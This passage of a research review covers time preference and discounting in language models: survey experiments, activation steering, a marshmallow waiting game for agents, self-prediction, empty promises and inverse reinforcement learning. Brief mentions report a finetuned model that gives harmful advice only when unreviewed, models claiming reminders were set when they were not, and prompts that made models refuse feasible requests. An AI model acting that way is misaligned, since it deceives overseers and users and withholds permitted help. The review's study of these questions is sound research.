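The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still picked the ten-year investment 47 to 53 percent of the time, and the size of the payoff made almost no difference. It chose mostly by the position of the investments in the question, rather than finding them equally attractive. A model that always takes the first option will pick the impossible ten-year investment half the time when each investment is listed first equally often.

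The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini made the coherent choice 95 to 100 percent of the time. But the smaller Claude models did so by following a simple either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can plan around a date. The GPT-5.4 models date from 2026, while the models in *EconEvals* came out no later than November 2025, so the interest rates it reports may not hold for current systems.

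### Changing the answers

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Each model saw a list of eight choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the number of the first row where it would choose the later payment. The researchers converted this number into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the instruction could change the factor by at most 0.33.

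Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that maximum. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. No model's answers depended on whether it was told it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States.

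This format hides inconsistent choices because the model gives only one answer. Even a model that names a row at random produces a well-defined discount factor.

The same version of GPT-4o that mishandled "future-oriented" scored 98 percent in *EconEvals* when the prompt stated an interest rate. So vague instructions about patience may fail even with a model that follows exact ones well.

Steering changes the model's internal state directly instead of through the prompt. Each layer of the network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for short-term answers and for long-term answers, average each set and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answers a new question.

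Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at a strength of 50, which raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times. That increase would turn an even chance into 77 percent. They had little room to steer harder, because the quality of the model's writing had already declined at 60.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) found larger effects in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. (Shenk also worked on the study of the smaller model.) They took the steering direction from questions that did not involve money, such as whether a project plan should consider the next 30 days or the next ten years. They then had a user ask the model whether to take one sum now or another after a delay of an hour to ten years. The table gives the results for the strongest steering in each direction. The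 multiple is the indifference point, averaged over all the delays.

| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate one | Share of answers choosing the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Toward the long term | 1.12 | 80% |

Most of the change came at long delays. With a ten-year delay, the model steered toward the short term always took the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times as large. Steering of the same strength in a random direction had a smaller effect and did not consistently make the model more or less patient.

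This was a very strong intervention, with the added numbers 36 to 63 percent as large as the model's normal activations, depending on the layer. Mráz and Shenk also warn that the direction may represent more than time, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention. On a travel-planning test, moderate steering toward the long term raised the share of commonsense checks that the model's itineraries passed, but the strongest steering lowered it.

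Both steering studies measured patience in single answers, and neither tested whether a steered model would keep to a plan. A more patient agent can still have time-inconsistent preferences.

### Whether the money means anything

A language model cannot spend $1000 and has no bills to pay while it waits. In one transcript from *Sparks of Rationality*, a model had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote that as an AI it had no preferences and could not receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

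The answers could come from financial text in the model's training data. In *EconEvals*, 14 of the 16 models had a fitted rate below 8 percent, which is in the range of ordinary interest rates and investment returns. A model that recommends waiting for $106 may just be applying the market rate, which is sound financial advice. The training data presumably also includes psychologists' questionnaires and many descriptions of how people answer them.

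Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have values in a meaningful sense. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, most of which did not involve delay. The largest models gave circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less than 1 percent of the time. When these models answered open-ended questions, they named the option they had rated highest more than 60 percent of the time. These results are good evidence that the answers are not random. But a model that applied a 5 percent interest rate to every question would also be coherent, and its coherence would not show that it cared about receiving the money.

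Whether a model has any use for money matters little when the model only gives advice. If someone asks whether to take $100 now or $105 in a month and follows the answer, the answer affects real money, and it is also what the experiment measures. The question matters much more for an agent that pursues a task of its own. Researchers would learn more about such an agent by offering it something that already matters in its task, such as points or extra computing time. Whether an agent's hypothetical choices predict its actions is a separate question.

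### Three choices on two days

Even a perfectly hyperbolic curve would not show that a model will abandon its plan when the date arrives, because the model made all the choices behind the curve from the standpoint of a single day. The economist Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency: Stationarity and Time Invariance*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse. They can be explained with the earlier rewards of 16 and 30 and three choices:

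- choice A, made on Monday: 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday;
- choice B, made on Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday;
- choice C, made on Tuesday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday.

Preferences are stationary if A and B always agree, so that delaying both rewards by a day makes no difference. They are time-invariant if A and C always agree, and time-consistent if B and C always agree. Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, if A agrees with both B and C, then B and C must agree.

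| Agent | A | B | C | Properties that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 30 | All three |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 16 | 30 | 16 | Time invariance only |
| Hyperbolic, repaired on Monday | 16 | 30 | 30 | Time consistency only |
| Exponential, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.4 overnight | 30 | 30 | 16 | Stationarity only |

The two hyperbolic agents make identical choices on Monday, so an experiment run only on Monday cannot distinguish them. Of the two, only the unrepaired agent reverses its choice on Tuesday. The last agent also reverses its choice, although its discounting on Monday is exponential.

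In Halevy's study of people, at least half of the subjects were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those had stationary preferences. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so present bias could not explain why they reversed their choices.

The experiments on language models bear only on stationarity, and mostly indirectly. Mazeika et al. and Fish et al. always made the smaller sum available immediately, so they observed only choices like A. Any claim about choices like B comes from the fitted curve. *Sparks of Rationality* included choices between two future dates, such as 14 and 28 days away, as well as choices between today and 14 days away. But its fitted model used only the number of days between the two dates, so it treated both examples the same way.

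Predicting reversals from stationarity requires knowing whether the model is time-invariant. Time invariance holds almost automatically if the developers don't change the model and every conversation starts empty, because choice A is then the same question on any day and the model should answer it the same way. A model that chose 16 in A and 30 in B would take the 16 on Tuesday, in a new conversation with no record of Monday's plan.

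An agent in the middle of a long task may have Monday's plan in its notes, along with the date and a record of everything that has happened since. It might wait because that was the plan, or take the 16 because the notes make the later reward look doubtful. A curve fitted to answers from empty conversations cannot show which it will do.

A proper test would give the same model all three choices, with the same rewards and a guarantee that both will arrive. Time would have to pass within a task, and the model would have to make choice C when the reward of 16 was available, without having learned anything new about either reward. The researchers should run choice C both with and without a record of the earlier plan, since a model that merely follows its notes may behave differently without them.

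They would also need many trials, because language models often answer the same question in different ways. A model that picks the 30 in 60 percent of trials on both days will choose differently in 48 percent of Monday–Tuesday pairs, even though its preferences haven't changed. A model shows a present-biased reversal if it chooses the 30 less often in C than in B. Choice A helps to show the cause. If the model chooses the 30 about as often in A as in C, uneven discounting can explain the reversal. If A matches B instead, something about the model or its situation changed between Monday and Tuesday.

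## Language-model agents told to wait, and what they foresee

No time passes when a language model answers a single question about money. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran a longer test based on the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which psychologists left a young child alone with a treat and promised a larger one for waiting. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or eat its marshmallow. Eating it earned 1 and ended the run, while waiting to the end earned 2. The minutes were imaginary, and before each choice the agent received a message with the number that had supposedly passed.

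The researchers ran this 84,540 times with eight models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek 3.1, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. By the standards of late 2026, all of them are small, old or both. The researchers varied four things:

- the age the agent was to play (child, adult, senior or none);
- its appetite (it craved the treat, liked it, was neutral, or had no stated appetite);
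- whether it could see what other agents were doing;
- whether it had to put questions to itself before choosing, or merely could.

This makes 64 conditions for each model. An agent might begin a run by noting that it was 75 years old and craved sweets.

### Who gave in, and when

Bogdanov and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here, an agent "survives" as long as it keeps waiting. The hazard at a step is the chance that an agent still waiting gives in at that step. Two groups in which 18 percent of agents give in can have very different hazards, because those agents may all give in at the same step in one group and gradually in the other.

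In all, 17.6 percent of the agents gave in, and 6.2 percent did so at the start. The raw count is 14,025 of 84,540, or 16.6 percent; the higher figure appears to be an average over the 512 combinations of model and condition. The paper also gives a median wait of about 17 steps for the agents that gave in, which cannot be right. The average wait over all runs was 16.5 steps, and the agents that lasted to the end account for nearly all of that, so the others must have waited fewer than five steps on average.

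*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives more detail on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 19,200 runs, 12.5 percent of agents gave in at the start and 24.1 percent gave in overall. These runs are probably part of the larger set rather than a second experiment, because both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs and almost the same number of Gemini agents that gave in.

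The table shows how each condition changed the odds of giving in at any step. A ratio of 1 means no change. If an agent playing an adult has a 1 percent chance of giving in at some step, a ratio of 8.65 means an agent playing a child has about an 8 percent chance.

| Comparison | All eight models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 | 66.3 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 | 7.55 |
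| Likes the treat instead of craving it | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Neutral instead of craving it | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| No stated appetite instead of craving it | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Must question itself instead of may | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Alone instead of seeing others | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The assigned characters had by far the largest effect on whether agents waited. Gemini was slightly more likely to give in when it could see other agents, with 75.4 percent of those agents waiting to the end, compared with 76.3 percent of isolated ones. This effect disappeared across the eight models.

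Requiring the agents to question themselves made matters slightly worse, although Manakina and colleagues had expected stricter instructions to help. They suggest that self-questioning may draw attention to the temptation, as thinking about the taste of a treat does for children.

### Present bias or stray choices

None of the discount functions in the first section predicts giving in at step 12, although it resembles the change of mind that present bias causes. At the start, a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.04 per minute values the two marshmallows, which are 20 minutes away, at 2/(1 + 0.8) = 1.11, so it prefers them to the one it has. Their value rises to 1.43 after ten minutes and 1.92 one minute before the end, so waiting becomes more attractive with every step. With k = 0.1, the two marshmallows are worth only 0.67 at the start, and the agent eats immediately.

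An agent with a fixed discount function, whether exponential or present-biased, will either eat the marshmallow at the first step or prefer to wait at every step. The reversal between Monday and Tuesday in the earlier example requires a smaller reward that is delayed at first and then becomes immediate, but the marshmallow is immediate from the start.

Only the 6.2 percent who gave in at the start could therefore be showing present bias. They could equally be impatient exponential discounters, since any such agent with δ below about 0.966 per minute would also eat at once. In one reported case that is especially hard to explain by discounting, GPT-4o mini, alone and playing an adult with a neutral appetite, waited until minute 17 of 20 and then ate the marshmallow.

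Language models choose with some randomness. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a stray choice at each of 20 steps, the chance that it gives in at some point is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 percent. That is close to the observed total, so the total alone is not evidence of bias. The timing fits this explanation less well, because a constant 1 percent chance would produce far fewer early failures than were observed.

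A mixture of agents with different error rates fits the timing too. Suppose 12 percent of the agents have an even chance of giving in at each step, and the rest have a chance of 0.3 percent:

| Explanation | Give in at the start | Give in later |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1 percent chance for everyone | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Mixture of 50 percent and 0.3 percent | 6.3% | 10.9% |
| Observed | 6.2% | 11.4% |

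The pooled hazard in this mixture falls only because the agents most likely to give in leave first; no individual agent becomes more patient. A sharp early peak followed by a long period in which few give in is therefore weak evidence of an early temptation that fades. Such a mixture is likely in an experiment with eight models and 64 conditions.

The hazard rose again between minutes 14 and 19 for two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. A mixture of constant error rates cannot produce a rise. Discounting cannot explain it either, because the larger reward was very close by then. Something about the long run of messages must have changed these models' choices, perhaps the growing number of references to time already spent waiting.

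The comparison across conditions is more informative than the timing. When the researchers removed both the age and the appetite from the prompt, nearly all the agents waited to the end. Random errors of 1 percent a step, or a present bias built into the models, should have persisted without a character to play. The simplest explanation is that the models were acting out the characters they were assigned. The published rules state the payoffs but do not tell the agent to collect as many marshmallows as possible, so an agent told to be a child with a craving may be following its instructions when it eats. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the characters may reflect objectives created by the prompt.

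The near-perfect waiting without characters also isn't strong evidence of patience, because the agent could see its earlier answers at each step. A model that has written "I wait" ten times may just be repeating itself. The researchers could check this by hiding the earlier answers in some runs.

### The reasons they gave

Agents wrote down their thinking before each choice. Bogdanov and colleagues had another model classify the reasons in the final thoughts of the agents that gave in, and two of the researchers checked 200 of its labels and mostly agreed. Impulse or craving accounted for 37.4 percent, weighing of costs and benefits for 34.4 percent, and fatigue for 10.6 percent. Impulse made up 42.6 percent of the explanations in steps 0 to 5 but only 16.0 percent in steps 14 to 19, when costs and benefits made up 42.4 percent and fatigue 19.7 percent.

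A program does not tire of waiting through 15 messages, and the researchers think the models had most likely learned how people write about self-control and reproduced it. Part of the shift from citing impulse to citing fatigue may also come from a change in which models were giving in. Gemini, which supplied a third of all the explanations, gave in mostly at the start and usually cited impulse, while the models that gave in late cited fatigue more often.

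Bogdanov and colleagues also report that longer deliberation went with more self-contradiction. However, they counted words such as "because", "if" and "but" per hundred words, which measures the density of reasoning rather than its length. The correlation is 0.04, so it explains less than 0.2 percent of the variation. In the quarter of explanations with the fewest such words, 0.43 percent contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89 percent in the quarter with the most.

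Part of this small link may come from how the researchers defined contradiction. They counted an explanation as contradictory if it contained one phrase in favor of waiting and another in favor of eating. "I should wait, but I'll eat it now" meets that definition and also adds a "but" to the word count, yet it is a coherent account of giving in. The analysis also covers only agents that gave in, so it cannot show that reasoning makes giving in more likely. The requirement to ask questions is better evidence on that point because the researchers assigned it themselves, and it raised the odds of giving in by just 10 percent.

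Much of what an agent writes before it eats may come after it has effectively made its choice, which is another reason not to read a preference into these explanations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, one of the eight models, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. In a typical decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also announced a decision, the preferred move had almost always settled before the announcement, typically by more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words).

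In three cases that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. An agent in the marshmallow game could similarly predict that waiting brings a larger reward, prefer that reward, and still produce the wrong answer.

### Models that describe their own behavior

Bogdanov and colleagues never asked an agent at the start whether it expected to wait until the end, so their experiment does not show whether the agents were naive or sophisticated, a distinction Manakina and colleagues mention as background. Research on whether models can describe their own behavior gives some idea of how the agents would have answered.

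Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models could describe behavior they had learned in training, without being trained to describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of that study's settings. In one, they trained a model to choose gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, over a smaller but certain reward. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and all of its answers matched its training. A model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly about 85 percent of the time, and models trained to get a conversation partner to say a particular word did so 56 to 72 percent of the time.

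None of the three settings involves delay. The risky gambles come closest, but preferring risk differs from preferring immediate reward. The closest example of a model trained to be short-sighted is in Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. That model recommended harmful quick fixes to users only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers, and ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish it from a normal model.

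The models' correct answers may not require much self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues could reproduce the effect by adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activations, much like the steering in the previous section. If that addition pushes the model toward the idea of risk, the model will choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked, without needing to examine its choices. The effect was also specific to each subject. When the researchers added the numbers from the risk setting and asked a model about its code, only about a fifth of the answers counted as self-aware, so a model that correctly calls itself a risk-taker could still be wrong about its patience.

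### Predicting what they will do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model can predict its own behavior in situations that nobody trained it to describe. They gave 12 models nine sets of tests on behaviors such as lying under pressure, breaking rules while using tools, and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. None of the sets was about delayed reward. They asked each model to predict how often it would misbehave in each of the many conditions in a set, then correlated the predictions with the behavior.

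| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
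| Average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

Predictions were no less accurate when the question did not refer to the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general idea of how AI assistants behave and little special knowledge of themselves. Large recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

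Mentioning "you" did have one clear effect. On tests where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. In the marshmallow game, an agent with this habit would presumably say that it would wait more reliably than others. To an observer, it would look naive or partially naive. But it could have learned to talk about itself this way without holding a belief that it would act on.

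These correlations measure how well a model predicts which situations will make it behave worse. They don't show whether it can predict a particular upcoming choice, as a sophisticated agent does when it plans backward from its later choices. The prediction tasks in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) come closer to testing this. In one, researchers give the model an ethical dilemma and ask it to predict which option it will favor after reasoning step by step, so they can compare the prediction with its eventual answer.

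Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve four models' predictions of their own behavior by training each model on its own record. The predictions improved for the kinds of behavior in the training data, but not more widely. The training also changed how the models behaved, so the predictions they learned to make partly described their behavior before training. A developer who trained a model to forecast its own impatience would therefore have to measure that impatience again afterward.

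### Promises about later

An agent's promises are also forecasts of its own actions. A chatbot may say "I'll remind you tomorrow" even though it runs only when a user writes to it. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) counted such promises in answers to 293 requests for services such as reminders, callbacks and monitoring. They tested four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and, separately, the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol.

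When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 percent of the smaller models' replies failed. Most of these promised something impossible, and the rest (8.7 percent of all replies) claimed to have already done it, as in "reminder set". GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 percent of its replies, but it judged every model, including itself, so its own figure warrants some caution. The automatic checks were also too strict, but Tang and colleagues calculate that the smaller models' failure rate would be at least 31.5 percent even if none of the disputed cases were failures.

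An empty promise doesn't involve time-inconsistent preferences, because the agent never reaches the next day and so cannot change its mind. Tang and colleagues distinguish empty promises from broken ones, which the agent could have kept but did not. Empty promises still matter for self-prediction. They show that a model can be wrong about its future because it doesn't know when it will be running or what it will remember, which is a more basic problem than bias.

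With a scheduling tool, an agent can make its promise real. If it calls the tool as it speaks, the reminder no longer depends on anything it chooses later. The smaller models did this in 54.8 percent of replies, and their failure rate with the tool was 14.8 percent. In about 8 percent of the cases where a promise needed a call, the model made the promise without calling the tool. (This leaves out replies in which it was still asking the user for details.)

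Tang and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They told the model in plain sentences when it would run and what it could remember. Without tools, failures fell from 45.9 to 25.0 percent, but with a scheduler they did not change.
- They added instructions to call the right tool or else decline. Failures without tools fell by 40.6 percentage points, but with a scheduler the models more often refused requests that they could have met, by 8.8 points.
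- They checked each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. Failures without tools fell by 42.5 points, and with a scheduler refusals rose by only 0.8 points.

None of these made the models more likely to use the scheduler when they should. So telling an agent the truth about its future may make it more honest without leading it to commit itself in advance. Whether the same would happen with a real temptation is unknown.

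### A forecast, a lock and a choice

There seems to be no published experiment in which a language-model agent forecasts its own choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, is offered a commitment device, and then chooses. All three parts could fit into one 20-step task. At step 10, the agent could take 16 units of something useful in the task, such as extra searches, or wait one step for 30. The smaller reward would then be distant when the agent plans and immediate when it chooses, a change that the marshmallow game lacked.

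At the start, the researchers would ask the agent which reward it wants and which it expects to take. They would then offer to lock away the 16 in exchange for part of the 30. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) treats removing options as a commitment device and notes that deadlines are a familiar example. The researchers could also use a payment that the agent forfeits if it takes the 16, similar to those in *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (2019).

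How much an agent would give up for the lock matters because an unbiased agent that knows it makes mistakes would also want the lock. If that agent mistakenly takes the 16 units instead of the 30 in one run out of ten, it loses 1.4 units on average, so it would give up as much as 1.4 units for the lock. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per step would give up as much as 12.5 of the 30, because at the start it values 16 units at step 10 (16/11 = 1.45) the same as 17.5 units at step 11.

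| Agent | Wants at the start | Forecast | Most it would pay | Takes at step 10 if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 30 | 30 | 0 | Waits for 30 |
| Consistent, but knows it errs in 10% of runs | 30 | 30 in 90% of runs | 1.4 | Waits in 90% of runs |
| Hyperbolic, naive | 30 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | 30 | 16 | 12.5 | 16 |

An offer at a price of 5 would therefore separate the agent that makes occasional mistakes from the one that expects to give in.

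Several controls would be necessary. Language models tend to go along with what a prompt proposes, so some runs should offer, at the same price, a useless lock that removes an option no agent would take. The real lock should fail at random in half the runs, to show what agents that buy it do when they remain free to choose. Agents should be told in advance about this chance of failure and that they won't be charged if the lock fails. They should not be given characters to play. Some runs should also keep both rewards in the future at the time of choice, to measure how often the model picks the smaller one by mistake.

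Asking for a forecast could also change the choice, because the agent may later read what it wrote and act to match it. Some runs should therefore replace the forecast with neutral text of the same length. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) used such a control to test a prompt telling agents to commit to a strategy. The prompt made their behavior less variable than the neutral text did, but there was no evidence that it made their answers more accurate. Likewise, steadier choices after a forecast would not show that the agent had predicted anything.

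Finally, the researchers should ask each model what AI agents in general would do at step 10. A model might predict that it will wait and that other agents will take the 16, then take the 16 itself. Such a model predicts correctly how agents behave but doesn't apply that prediction to itself. An overseer could still use the prediction by asking about other agents. If the model is wrong about both itself and other agents, the overseer will have to rely on watching what it does.

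## Inferring discounting from what an agent does

An observer who cannot rely on an agent's account of itself can still infer its goals from its actions, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. Most versions assume that the agent picks the best action for its goals, apart from random mistakes. If the agent is time-inconsistent, that assumption can lead the observer to infer the wrong goals. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers an agent's discounting, self-knowledge and beliefs together with its goals.

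### Two routes to lunch

Their example is a walker looking for lunch in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. The walker prefers the café overall, but the shortest way there passes one of the doughnut shops.

For illustration, doughnuts are worth 16, lunch at the café is worth 30, and the walker gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1+d). The first doughnut shop is in another direction from the café, and the second is on the short route, one step before the café. A longer route to the café avoids both shops.

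| Destination | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| First doughnut shop | 8 | 16/9 = 1.78 |
| Second doughnut shop | 9 | 16/10 = 1.60 |
| Café by the short route | 10 | 30/11 = 2.73 |
| Café by the long route | 14 | 30/15 = 2.00 |

Alice, the naive walker, takes the short route because she expects to reach the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, she values the doughnuts at 16 and the café, one step away, at 15, so she goes in.

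Beth, the sophisticated walker, foresees that she would stop for doughnuts on the short route, which makes it worth only 1.60 to her, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the first doughnut shop, which is nearer than the second. If the café were worth more than 32, she could safely take the short route, because she would resist the doughnuts at the door.

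In the program, the two walkers differ in a single number. The value of an action that the walker imagines taking d steps from now is

utility/(1 + kd) + expected value of the next action, at delay d + 1.

To predict that next action, Alice assumes her later self will choose with the delay set to d + 1, and so will weigh everything as she does now. Beth resets the delay to 0, because her later self will treat that moment as the present. Both walkers choose with some randomness but choose better actions more often.

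### Weighing the explanations

The program applies Bayesian inference to many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discount rate k, randomness and type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). For each one, it multiplies the prior probability of such a walker by the probability that she would take the observed route. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A time-consistent walker who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the first shop, which was closer, and one who wanted the café would have kept going, since she had almost reached it. When the program assumes that Alice knows the streets, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than doughnuts, but not enough to resist them. With the numbers above, the café must be worth more than 19.6, or she would have gone straight to the first doughnut shop, and less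 than 32, or she would have walked past the second.

Such a narrow range counts against the naive explanation. Suppose the observer initially considers any value for the café from 0 to 50 equally likely, so that a naive walker would take Alice's route about a quarter of the time. Suppose also that the observer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Alice is consistent and a 10 percent chance that she is naive. A consistent walker has a 2 percent chance of straying into the second shop. Multiplying each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the route gives 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for the naive explanation and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the consistent one. The probability that Alice is naive therefore still rises from 10 to 58 percent.

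Another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program also finds this explanation, and one walk cannot rule it out.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by the same person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A version that assumed consistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. It had to treat the trip to the café as a random slip, so its predictions of her next choice were vague. The full program put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 percent, and higher when it assumed very erratic walkers were rare. An assistant built on the version that assumed consistency would presumably send her to the doughnut shops she was trying to avoid.

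The researchers compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the streets and had chosen the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In the second experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than time inconsistency. The program also ranked those explanations higher.

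In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 27 of them (54 percent) thought the walker preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that the judges leaned toward the café, but it does show that many of them did more than count visits. Because the walkers were invented, the agreement between the program and the judges shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that it can infer what a real person wants.

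### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

The program can find only the biases that somebody has written into it, and it can do harm if that list is wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. An assistant that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might instead conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

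Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans. Given a map and a set of rewards, the network predicts the agent's move at every square. They then held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until its predictions matched the agent's behavior in a new task.

The tests used simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids, with a reward or penalty on seven squares in each grid. One agent was optimal. The others were a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, an agent that planned only a few steps ahead, and two that misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors.

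The method assumes that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the true rewards are known for some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. In the first version, the researchers knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks and inferred the rest. In the second, they knew none of the rewards. They first trained the network on a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased agent.

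To score each method, Shah and colleagues planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the highest possible true reward the plan earned:

| Method | All 12 agents | Naive | Naive with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network, assumes only random errors | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network, learns the bias, some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
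| Network, learns the bias, no rewards known | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Exact planner, assumes a nearly optimal agent | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

Learning the bias scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the better of the two fixed assumptions. However, a neural network only approximates planning. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 86.9 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the gain.

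Their figures support that conclusion only for agents that make no random errors, and real behavior is rarely free of them. For the naive agent without errors, the exact planner, which ignored the bias, did better than the network that tried to learn it. The program was given the agent's choice in every square, including squares far from any temptation, which presumably made the bias easy to ignore. Once the naive agent made random errors, the exact planner's score fell by half, and the network that learned from known rewards recovered nearly all of the loss.

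### Behavior that fits any goal

The extra assumptions were unavoidable because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, behavior alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its errors. In Shah and colleagues' summary of the proof, any goal can be paired with a planner that ignores its goal and always does what the agent did. Together, that goal and planner explain the behavior perfectly.

Alice may therefore like doughnuts and be good at getting them, or hate doughnuts and always do the opposite of what would serve her. More observations don't help, because both explanations fit them equally well. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either, since "gets as much of this as possible" is about as simple as "gets as little as possible of the opposite".

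Shah and colleagues ran into this problem when they left out the initial training on an optimal agent and had the network learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch. This version predicted the naive agent's moves better than any other. After the researchers rearranged the walls, it was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the version with the initial training. But planning with the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6 percent of the possible reward, compared with 87.5 percent for the version with the initial training. Such a network could be useful to an overseer who only needs to forecast an agent's next move, but not to an assistant that is supposed to get people what they want.

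### Finishing at the last minute

Heidhues and Strack (2019) show in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* that an observer who knows an agent wants to finish a task, but sees only when it does so, cannot determine the agent's present bias. An agent without present bias may also wait, hoping the task will be easier tomorrow.

Two workers must each finish a job today or tomorrow, and the effort it takes varies from day to day. The first worker has consistent preferences, and her effort is either 2 or 4 with equal chances. Tomorrow's effort would be 3 on average, so she works today only if today's effort is 2. The second has a β of 1/2 and a δ of 1, and his effort is either 2 or 10 with equal chances. Tomorrow's effort would be 6 on average, which he discounts to 3, so he also works today only if today's effort is 2. Each finishes today half the time, so an observer who doesn't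 know the effort levels cannot tell which worker is biased.

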